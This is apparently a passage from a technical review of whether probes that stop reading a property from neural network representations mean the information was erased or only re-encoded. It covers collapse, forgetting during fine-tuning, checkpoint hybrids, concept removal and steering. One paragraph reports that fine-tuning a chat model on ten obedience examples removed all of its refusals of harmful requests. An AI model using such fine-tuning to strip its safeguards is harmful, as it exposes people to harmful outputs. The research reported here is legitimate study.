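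Sakamoto and Sato also estimate how long collapse takes. For fully connected networks that meet certain conditions, the number of steps needed to fit the training data grows as 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The number needed for collapse grows as 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. With weak weight decay, collapse can come long after the network has fitted its data. In their experiments on MNIST, stronger weight decay brought forward both collapse and the fall in surplus information. (Their estimates of that information sometimes came out negative, which true mutual information cannot be.)

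This suggests another reason why Kleinman and colleagues saw no fall with small learning rates or large batches. Training may have stopped too early. A batch of 512 images gives a quarter as many steps per epoch as a batch of 128. The learning rate also shrank by 3% per epoch, so the rates summed over all epochs come to at most about 33 times the initial rate, no matter how long training runs. For a network that starts at 0.01, that total is less than a network that starts at 0.1 reaches in its first four epochs. The theorem does not cover a ResNet-18, but longer runs at a constant small rate could test this explanation.

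Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared cluster tightness with mutual information in about 500 trained models with built-in noise. Models with tighter clusters did not reliably have lower mutual information, and under some training settings the relationship reversed. Strong noise can obscure the input even when the vectors are widely spread. Adilova and colleagues also point to reversible networks, which classify images as well as the best conventional ones despite having little capacity for collapse. Accurate classification therefore does not require discarding the rest of the input.

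### Ten classes in five groups

Yang and colleagues tested whether any distinctions survive inside the clusters. They merged the classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on the five pair labels showed neural collapse by the usual measures. They then computed the average squared distance between the last-layer vectors of every two original classes. Images of the same original class were closer together than images of the two classes in a pair, even long after the network had stopped making mistakes on its training data.

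The ten original classes formed clusters early in training, and the paired classes moved closer together later. Kleinman and colleagues found a similar order, but the two studies differ on what remained at the end of training.

To measure how much class information remained, Yang and colleagues recovered the labels without using them. They mapped each pair's vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together, and split the resulting points into two clusters with a clustering algorithm. They then trained a linear classifier on the original vectors, using the ten clusters as labels, and tested it on new images. Because the clusters had no class names, they tried every way of matching clusters to classes and reported the best score.

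The classifier identified more than 93% of test images correctly, about as many as a linear probe trained with the true labels. If the vectors contained only the pair, it could do no better than about 50%. By Fano's inequality, 93% accuracy on ten equally common classes leaves at most 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the class, so the vectors carry at least 2.73 bits about it. The pair accounts for only 2.32 of these bits.

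In a run of 1,000 epochs, the distances and the t-SNE plots still showed separate classes within the pairs. Yang and colleagues also prove, for a small network trained on four clusters of artificial data with two labels, that clusters with the same label remain distinguishable. The proof covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out the clusters merging later.

They found the same fine structure in DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture without residual connections. In VGG, the two classes of each pair were about as close to each other as images of a single class were, even early in training. This doesn't prove that VGG lost the distinction, because a linear probe might find a small but consistent difference along one direction that could go unnoticed in an average distance, which combines differences in all directions.

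Similar classes also tended to merge. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles mixed in the t-SNE plots, as did crabs and lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains remained separate from the two-wheelers, although all five classes belong to the same group. The classes separated much better when the network was trained on random groups. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' suggestion that a network trained on the official groups learns little about the differences between classes in the same group.

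### Which differences could explain the opposite results

The networks in the two CIFAR-10 experiments were almost the same, but the groups and the decoders were not.

| | Kleinman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Labels in training | Two groups of five classes | Five groups of two classes |
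| Class information beyond the group | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Decoder | Two hidden layers, dropout of 0.7 | Clustering, then a linear classifier |
| Examples for fitting the decoder | 7,500 | The whole training set |
| Score | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
| Class information found at the end | None beyond the group | More than 93% of images correct |

The grouping probably contributed to this result, because the odd group contains cats and dogs as well as automobiles and trucks, and a network may merge such similar classes. The pairs in the other experiment mostly combine an animal with a vehicle. But similarity cannot explain the whole result, because the decoder also failed to tell automobiles from cats.

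The decoder probably failed because it was hard to fit once the differences between classes had become small compared with the differences between groups. It had enough capacity, since a network with two hidden layers can represent anything a linear classifier can, and linear classifiers succeeded in the experiment with pairs.

Dropout could have this effect. Suppose each of 200 hidden units responds to the group with strength 1 and to the class with strength 0.01, and the next layer combines them to pick out the class as well as possible. If dropout removes 70% of the units at random and scales up the rest, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11, roughly ten times the class signal. The decoder could avoid this by cancelling the group signal in its first layer, but it would have to learn this from 7,500 examples in 50 epochs, and its penalty on large weights would have made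 that harder.

The clustering method avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues clustered each pair separately, so the large distances between pairs did not affect the results. t-SNE can also reveal clusters that lie very close together, because it arranges points by their nearest neighbours.

The choice of score may have widened the gap, because confident mistakes raise cross-entropy even when a decoder often predicts the right class. The training schedules also differed, and Yang and colleagues found that the fine structure was stronger with some learning rates and weight decays than with others, so one network may have collapsed further than the other.

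On balance, the result for pairs makes erasure a doubtful explanation for the fall around epoch 100, because a ResNet-18 trained with almost the same settings can look collapsed and still hold the classes in a linearly readable form. The result doesn't show that the same is true of a network trained on two groups.

No published study appears to have applied both decoders to the same checkpoints, though the test would take little compute. A researcher could train the network on even and odd classes, save checkpoints before and after probe accuracy falls, and subtract each group's mean from its vectors. Rescaling what remains to a standard size would remove the advantage of the group signal. The researcher could then train linear and nonlinear probes, without dropout, on the whole training set to separate automobiles from cats. If the probes still succeed after epoch 100, the class signal shrank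 and the original decoder failed to detect it. If they succeed at the earlier checkpoint but fail at the later one even after rescaling, erasure becomes much more plausible.

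## When a language model is fine-tuned, is what the probe lost still there?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained network on new, usually narrower data. It often makes the network fail at things it could do before. Researchers who study these failures have the advantage of a copy from before the failure. They can measure both copies, translate between their internal representations, and even assemble a working network from parts of each.

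### Four comparisons between two checkpoints

| Comparison | Result after erasure | Result after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe on the new representations | Fails | Fails if the directions have changed |
| Map from the new representations to the old, then the old probe | Fails | Succeeds if the map can undo the change |
| Hybrid of new early layers and old later layers | Fails | Succeeds if the old layers can read the new format |
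| Retraining on the old task | As slow as for a network that never learned it | Fast |

Success with a probe, a map or a hybrid shows that the information is present, but failure could mean that it was erased or re-encoded. If the old probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the model now encodes the property in new directions.

The researcher has to fit the map from the new checkpoint's activations to the old one's. When the network in the two-bit example goes from storing (a, b) to storing (b, b), a map from old to new fits perfectly, but no map from new to old can recover a. The researcher should also check whether the old probe works on the map's output, because a map can fit well overall and still miss the property. If the property accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the old activations, a map can explain the other 99.9% without recovering it.

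To build a hybrid, a researcher runs the input through the first layers of one checkpoint and passes the resulting states to the remaining layers of the other. This needs no probe or labels, but it tests only for information that the receiving layers use. The researcher can also exchange the states at only some token positions, but then the other positions may supply the information, so success is weaker evidence.

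Relearning tests what remains in the weights rather than in the activations. Quick relearning is weak evidence that the old ability survived, because a good starting point speeds up learning in general. For example, a network trained on English will learn French faster than one with random weights, even if it has never seen French. Slow relearning is ambiguous too, since the network may still have the ability but first have to unlearn a strong tendency not to use it.

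### Old tasks in continual learning

Researchers in continual learning made these comparisons before researchers studying language models did. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, point out that shuffling the features that enter an output layer would ruin its accuracy without losing any information. They therefore refitted linear probes on old tasks. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned the classes of CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a refitted probe still scored 64.8%. Making the layers four times as wide raised the probe's score to 70.5% but barely changed the network's own final accuracy, which was 21.2%.

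They also compared their probes with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. It equals 1 when the arrangements are identical up to rotation and uniform scaling. After a ResNet learned a second task, CKA in its last block was only 0.22, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of severe forgetting. But the refitted probe's accuracy had fallen only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Any large rearrangement lowers CKA, even a harmless one, so a low value doesn't indicate erasure.

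Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a refitted probe may do well because of features the network would have had anyway. They divide the loss by what the network gained from the task in the first place:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

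Suppose a network trains on a task with five classes. Its output accuracy rises from 20%, which is chance, to 80% during the task and later drops to 26%, a loss of 54 points. The accuracy of a refitted probe rises from 62% to 80% and later drops to 64%, a loss of 16 points. The output has lost 90% of its gain and the probe 89%, so forgetting is about equal by this measure, although the probe lost far fewer points.

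Hess and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on a sequence of small image classification tasks. For all but the earliest tasks, the probe lost nearly all the accuracy gained from learning the task, and so did the network's own output. They then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. After a few more tasks, a probe for the omitted task did almost as well on this network as on the one that had learned it. The accuracy that survived in the first network therefore came mostly from features the network also learns from other tasks. This doesn't establish erasure, because the probes were linear and could have missed information encoded nonlinearly. But to show that what the network learned from a task survives, a refitted probe has to do better than the same probe on a network that never learned the task.

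What remains of an old task may also fade slowly. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the loss at the output shallow forgetting and the loss in a refitted linear probe deep forgetting. They study what happens to old classes after neural collapse on the current ones. Gradient updates then act only along the directions that separate the current classes. The average vector of an old class lies outside these directions, where only weight decay affects it:

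mean at step t = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) × mean at step t₀

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and t₀ is the step at which the collapse is complete. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the signal shrinks tenfold in about 46,000 steps. It does not reach zero, so it is erased only at a given resolution. Lanzillotta and colleagues define deep forgetting as irreversible, but a linear probe can't establish irreversibility. They also found that replaying a small store of old examples during training was enough to keep old classes linearly separable, whereas keeping the output accurate took a much larger store.

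### Facts that return

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter version of the relearning test to factual knowledge in language models. They trained a model on statements giving the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictitious people, then taught it to answer questions about those people. Within 150 steps of further training on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

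They then retrained the model on half of the old questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. This retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it couldn't supply the birthday of a person it didn't cover. The model answered nearly 100% of the held-out questions correctly when retraining began at step 150, and 96% when it began at the end of training on the new people, so the weights had kept almost all of the facts.

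The same paper includes a test of the weaker kind. Training a chat model on ten examples with instructions for absolute obedience reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. The old safety training may have survived, but refusing is a single general behaviour, and a capable model might learn it again from ten examples.

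Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case in which a model partly recovered old facts without retraining on them. They trained a transformer on two groups of fictitious people, A and B, drawing each group's hometowns and other attributes from a separate list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

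They explain this with a small model of memory in which each fact has a key, a vector that stands for its subject:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All keys share the unit vector μ, while each fact has its own eᵢ, nearly perpendicular to the others, so the overlap between two keys is about α. Every training step on a new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts, in proportion to this overlap. Because the new answers all come from one list, the early steps push in a common direction, and all the old states shift together towards the answers on that list. With 1,000 new facts and α = 0.5, this common push has 500 times the weight of the push that teaches any single fact, so the shift comes first.

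The network then normalises each state to a fixed length. If s is the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part specific to a fact, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the normalised state. When s reaches 3σ, this share has fallen from 1 to 0.32, and the model gives answers from the wrong list. Later, the model has to use the specific parts to tell the new facts apart, so training removes the shift and the old facts become readable again.

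Palit and colleagues tested this account in the transformer by averaging the change in the model's output scores over all A facts about the same attribute, then subtracting that average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. That is good evidence that the facts had survived, because one average per attribute can't contain each person's answer.

Palit and colleagues tracked facts that OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, already knew. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. In both cases, most of the old facts returned when they removed the direction that accounted for the largest part of the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of equal size had no effect. So even a permanent loss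 of recall can be mostly a loss of access. The slow erosion of old facts remained after this correction, and it is unclear whether a more elaborate one would undo it. They tested only one pretrained model, and their two kinds of new facts differed in more ways than the one they consider decisive.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured behaviour and representations in the same model, using an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew exactly. Each sentence starts as one symbol, which expands into two, and each new symbol expands the same way until the fourth level produces 16 tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each with six interchangeable expansions, or rules, at every level. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can always work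 back from the tokens to the symbols.

Luo and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of each symbol's six rules. Nothing in these sentences contradicted the other three rules.

The share of deleted rules in the models' generated text soon fell from one half to nearly zero, starting at the bottom level. The time this took grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept per symbol, this took about five times as long at the top level as at the bottom.

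The model's representations changed much later than its output. The researchers took a sentence, replaced one kept rule with a deleted rule for the same symbol, and compared the model's states for the two versions. After the model stopped generating deleted rules, the states stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps before they began to diverge.

A linear probe gave the same timing. Luo and colleagues fitted it to identify a symbol in sentences made with only kept rules, then tested it on sentences in which a deleted rule expressed that symbol. With only 72 deleted rules per level, memorising which symbol each one stood for would have been a serious risk, but the probe couldn't do this because the fitting data contained no deleted rules. High accuracy therefore means that the model itself still treated deleted and kept rules as equivalent.

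The design makes a fall in accuracy harder to interpret, because accuracy would fall either if the model no longer distinguished the symbols behind deleted rules or if it stored them in a new format. The tokens are still in the input, so a probe fitted on deleted rules might read the symbols from the states. Luo and colleagues describe the representations as lost, and their other measurements support this in a practical sense. At about the same time as probe accuracy fell, the models became worse at predicting the end of a sentence whose earlier part used deleted rules, so they could no longer use those rules in context. This shows that the models lost the equivalence they had learned, which is different from erasing the input.

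The slow change in representations seems to result from accumulated noise in training. The Adam optimiser takes steps of roughly size η, the learning rate, so t steps in the same direction move the weights a distance of about ηt. Random steps partly cancel, and move the weights only about η√t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for directed change and 1/η² for random change, so tripling the learning rate should speed up directed change threefold and random change ninefold. The suppression of deleted rules followed the threefold pattern, and the change in representations followed the ninefold one.

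Two further experiments support this. The researchers changed the loss so that it stopped penalising tokens that were already very unlikely, which removed the pressure against deleted rules. The representations still changed on the same schedule. When the researchers instead pulled the weights strongly enough towards their pretrained values, the probe stayed accurate for the whole run, although the model still avoided the deleted rules. Strong weight decay made the change happen earlier, as one might expect from the fading signal that Lanzillotta and colleagues describe.

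### How fast the deleted rules came back

Luo and colleagues also retrained their models on the full grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning, and counted the steps until the deleted rules reappeared. When retraining began after the models had stopped using the rules but before their representations changed, rules at the upper three levels returned in fewer steps than a new network needed to learn them. From the latest starting point, only the top-level rules returned faster than in a new network, and rules at the lower three levels took longer.

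These results come from a single run, but they show why relearning time is a poor measure of what a representation contains. Relearning time began to rise while the probe was still almost perfect, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable and retraining had to reverse that. At the bottom level, relearning was slower than learning from scratch at every starting point, including those where probe accuracy indicated that the representations were intact.

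An experiment with real text shows the opposite error. The researchers trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps. When retrained from that point, it regained French almost immediately. When retrained from step 1,000 or later, it took far longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English.

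That English-only model still learned French faster than a network with random weights. If the researchers had compared their fine-tuned model only with the random network, they would have concluded that it remembered some French, even though most of its advantage came from knowing English. The English-only model is the same kind of control as the network that Hess and colleagues trained with one task left out.

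### Post-training in six model families

Post-training is the series of fine-tuning stages that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training. The models read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Laubrock scored both the answers and the probes with d′, which measures how well two classes are separated. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, and a negative value means the ordering is reversed.

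Laubrock tested linear probes trained on the original model on the post-trained models, and vice versa, after standardising each model's activations. At the text's own positions, the average drop in the probes' scores was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of the probes were at the maximum measurable score, where a small change would not show, so the chat messages are the most informative test. The largest drop there was 0.16. Authorship is also easy to preserve at these positions, because classifiers that only counted words separated the texts at least as well as the probes did.

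At the last position, where the model forms its answer, carried probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Refitting didn't always close the gap. In four of the six families, refitted probes also did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts:

| Model | Change in refitted probe, newspaper segments | Change in refitted probe, textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
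| Gemma 3 4B | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.57 | −0.47 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.41 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | no decline listed | −0.38 |

Laubrock concludes that post-training degraded the information at the answer position in some models. However, the probes were linear and had only 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries to learn from, so accuracy could also have fallen because the information became harder for a linear probe to read or because the probes fit poorly. The same models still carried authorship information at the text positions, so they had not erased it from the layer as a whole.

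A training experiment in the same paper gave a clearer case of re-encoding. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. On the newspaper segments, the scores of probes carried over from the original model fell by 2.09 at the last position in the upper layers, while probes refitted to the fine-tuned model did about as well as probes had in the original. Training with random labels also lowered the carried probes' scores by 0.86, although it barely changed the model's answers, so a carried probe can fail after changes that have little to do with the property.

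### What the hybrids showed

Laubrock built hybrids for two models, combining the original version of each with the version after supervised fine-tuning. In this stage of post-training, a model learns to imitate example answers. The scores below are for the models' own judgments of the textbook summaries.

| Network | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
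| Original early layers, fine-tuned later layers | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.01 (first 16 layers) |
| Fine-tuned early layers, original later layers | −0.50 (first 8 layers) | −0.48 (first 6 layers) |
| Original, with fine-tuned states after the text at layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

Swapping the early layers was enough to restore or impair the model's judgments. With original early layers, the fine-tuned later layers judged at least as well as the original model, so they could still use the information they received. With fine-tuned early layers, the original later layers did badly. Probes could still read authorship from the fine-tuned states, so this poor performance does not show that the information was erased. The Apertus hybrid also did worse than both of its source models, which suggests that its halves were poorly matched.

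Laubrock located the change more precisely by exchanging states at selected positions. When the original Apertus received the fine-tuned states of the text at layer 16, its score remained 0.43. The states after the text, which belong to the question and the answer cue, accounted for the whole difference at this depth. In lower layers, the fine-tuned text states did reduce the score of Apertus, but not that of OLMo 2. The result at layer 16 supports the view that the text states kept the information the original model needs, although later positions had already received information from the original text states in the layers below. For OLMo 2, this exchange provides little evidence of whether the information was preserved, because the original model already scored at chance and its score could not show a loss.

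Laubrock repeated the experiment on a task that fine-tuning improved, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning. But the original models' answers scored only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, and fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54. In OLMo 2, inserting only the fine-tuned states of the statement at layer 12 into the original model transferred 82% of the improvement, so the original later layers could use the new states to produce better answers. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement.

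## Does the later model still use the property?

Laubrock used hybrids to test whether one checkpoint's later layers could work with another's states. Researchers can also intervene in a single checkpoint by changing what a layer holds about a property and measuring the effect on the output. If later layers depend on that information, the layer has not erased it, even if every probe fails.

### Presence, readability and use

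A property is present in a representation if some decoder, however complicated, could recover it. It is readable if a stated class of probes can extract it. The model uses it if changing only that property in the representation would change the model's output.

A readable property must be present, and so must a used one, because the layers above can only respond to differences that reach them. But a model can ignore what a probe reads and use what the probe misses, so there are four combinations:

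| | Output depends on the property | Output does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe can read it | Word class (noun, verb and so on) in BERT's last layer | Phrase boundaries in the same layer |
| Probe cannot read it | A word's first letter in a steered Llama 3.1 8B | Sums the task does not need in Tsiokos's records game, after training |

Both BERT examples come from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed each property and checked whether BERT could still predict words. The Llama example comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable*, where adding a suitable vector led the model to produce correct first letters, although no decoder had found them. In the records game, probes of the trained network may do no better than guessing at the four unneeded sums. This last combination is the only one in which the network may have lost the property completely.

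A wrong answer doesn't show that the model ignored a property, because the property can affect the answer scores without changing which one is highest. For example, if a model's state z is 0 or 1 and its scores for two possible answers are 0 and z − 2, it always gives the first answer, but the second score reveals z exactly. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tests whether models can look up an entry in a short list in the prompt. At the end of Pythia-1.4B's training, one probe identified the right entry on 95% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 17% for guessing among the listed entries. The model didn't necessarily discard that information. When the researchers fitted one decoder to Pythia's final state and another to its answer scores, they detected no advantage for the state on the late checkpoint's errors. A test of use should therefore examine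 all of the model's scores as well as its top answer.

### Removing the property

Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on, by projecting the representations onto the remaining ones.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the commonest answer.
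4. Pass the cleaned representations to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
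|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Word class (45 kinds) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Word class (12 kinds) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The evidence of use is clearest for the 12 word classes. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for this is weak, because the removal left only 30 directions and random removal did nearly as much damage. They also gave the model the correct labels after each removal and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 word classes but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Phrase boundaries were easy to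 read from the model, but removing them made no difference to accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use these boundaries in earlier layers, which a removal from the last layer would not affect.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes much less. It relies on a theorem that a linear probe scored by cross-entropy or another convex loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the property. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing each representation with its class average never raises a linear probe's expected loss. If the averages are all equal, the probe then receives the same vector every time, so it cannot beat a constant guess.

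LEACE makes the averages coincide by rescaling the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction, projecting out the directions that correlate with the property, and reversing the rescaling. It changes the representations less than any other affine edit that makes the averages coincide. For 18 word classes in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older procedure removed 360 and still left some of the property readable. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses word class. The older procedure did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the peak at layer 6 may have come from damage to other information.

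The same paper removes word class from the input to every layer of a model in turn. This raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. That is worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone, which suggests that the edit disrupted the later layers in other ways besides removing word class. The increase in loss is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a property.

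### What removal says about a falling curve

If removing a property from a late checkpoint harms its predictions more than removing random directions does, the checkpoint still encodes some of the property linearly and probably uses it. In that case, the model lost at most part of the information when probe accuracy fell.

If removal has no effect, the property may be unused, erased or re-encoded. In the two-bit example, the later network stores (a XOR b, b), so the pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1) when a = 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) when a = 1. Both sets average (½, ½), so LEACE changes nothing, and a later layer that computes a from the pair works as before. If the network stores (b, b) instead, it has erased a, but the averages are again equal and LEACE again changes nothing. A researcher would therefore get the same null result whether the network uses a or has erased it.

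Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores at chance. This holds only if the probe is at least as powerful as the layers above the representation. A null result is even weaker evidence if the probe reuses directions found at an earlier checkpoint, because a rotation could have moved the property out of those directions.

Nonlinear removal would help, but *LEACE* conjectures that no general method for it is both practical and harmless to the rest of the representation. In the worst case, a network could store the property in encrypted form. Even the linear guarantee is limited, because it concerns average convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in two groups and still be informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 1 three times in four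 and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a random member of the second group scores higher than a member of the first 75% of the time.

A null result can also arise because the model uses the property somewhere else. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1 point for a random link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network does not need the depth directions to predict brackets. However, their interventions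 on the vectors that attention compares suggest that the same geometry helps to direct attention, so the null result does not establish that the model never uses depth.

### Steering towards an answer

In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the representation and lets the remaining layers run. The usual vector is the average activation on inputs that have the property minus the average on inputs that lack it. If the output changes in the intended way, the later layers can act on that direction. This result does not show that the representation already contained the property, because the researcher may have supplied it.

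*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* separates these cases on the list task. On trials the model got wrong, the researchers steered it towards the right answer, towards the answer a probe had decoded, or in a random direction.

| Pythia-1.4B at step | Errors | Repaired by steering to the right answer | Repaired by steering to the probe's answer | Repaired by a random direction |
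|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer fixed 80% of errors, so the later layers could already act on such a direction. This doesn't show that the state held the answer, because the researchers used the correct label to choose the direction. Steering towards the probe's answer does use information in the state, but it didn't fix errors often until later in training. Some of that change may be due to the researchers selecting the layer separately at each checkpoint.

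*Steerable but Not Decodable* applies steering where decoders fail. To compute a task's function vector, it averages the last token's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracts the average over 15 prompts without examples. It then adds the vector to the model's activations on new prompts without examples. The tasks include naming capitals, forming plurals and giving a word's first letter. A task counts as steerable if the model then gets more than 10% of answers right. It counts as readable if, at the best layer, the logit lens ranks the right token in its top ten on more than 10% of prompts.

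In the study, only 3 of the 72 combinations of model and task showed the expected pattern, in which the logit lens could read answers that steering could not bring out. Another 58 were both steerable and readable, and 1 was neither. The other 10 are the steerable-only cases described earlier, and the nonlinear probe also failed on five of them. One of the ten is the capitals task in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering reached 88% and the logit lens 5.6%.

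To guard against memorisation, the study trained a control probe for every nonlinear probe, using the same activations but with the labels shuffled among the inputs. A probe had to beat its control by 5 percentage points to count as a success. Six apparent successes failed this test, all for the colour of objects. The real probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses on 82% to 88% of test items, but the controls did so on 88% to 99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can do well by guessing the same ones for every object.

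The control correctly ruled out these successes, but it also weakens the claim that the answers could not be decoded. Three of the five remaining cases are object colours, and with ten guesses the real probe had little room to beat the control probe, even if every colour could be decoded from the activations. Counting only the first guess would have been a better test. A fourth case is synonyms, where a probe tested on new words may need to predict tokens that were never labels in its training data. These objections affect the first-letter case in Llama least.

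All the decoders read activations from before steering, so the later layers may have computed the answer only after the steering vector specified the task. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the logit lens decoded the right colour on 1.2% of prompts before steering and 91.8% afterwards. Even so, the activations before steering must have contained the object's identity, at the last position or an earlier one that attention could reach. If a late checkpoint still gives input-specific answers under steering, it has not erased the distinctions that those answers require.

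Steering can also fail when the information is present. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, built steering vectors from the difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers. Across 24 concepts and five models, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted the strength of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe found the right answer on more than 70% of prompts in each of five groups, but the logit lens did not find it on any prompt and steering had no effect.

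The apparent contradiction with the function-vector study arises because the vectors do different jobs. Billa's vectors push the model towards one answer, so they need to align with what the output layer reads. A function vector specifies the task, and the model then works out the answer. Billa's result means that when probe accuracy falls and steering has no effect, the evidence is consistent with nonlinear re-encoding as well as erasure.

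The response to steering also changes during training for other reasons. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that, across checkpoints of the Crystal model, linear steering began to work only in later stages, separately from the ability to express an emotion when prompted. A checkpoint can therefore have a concept before steering can bring it out.

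### Exchanging the property between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces part of one input's representation with the same part from another input:

1. Run the model on a source input and save the part thought to hold the property.
2. Run the model on a base input, and overwrite that part with the saved values.
3. Work out what the answer should be if the base input had the source's value of the property and were otherwise unchanged.
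4. Check whether the model gives that answer, and repeat over many pairs.

The exchange is a stricter test than removal because it predicts a particular new answer, whereas almost any damage can make a model worse. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes the same standard in earlier work, where an intervention must change one factor and produce an effect in a predicted direction. The exchanged values also come from the network's own processing of a real input. If the exchange produces the predicted answer at a late checkpoint, that part of the representation carries the property and the layers above use it, so the property has not been erased there.

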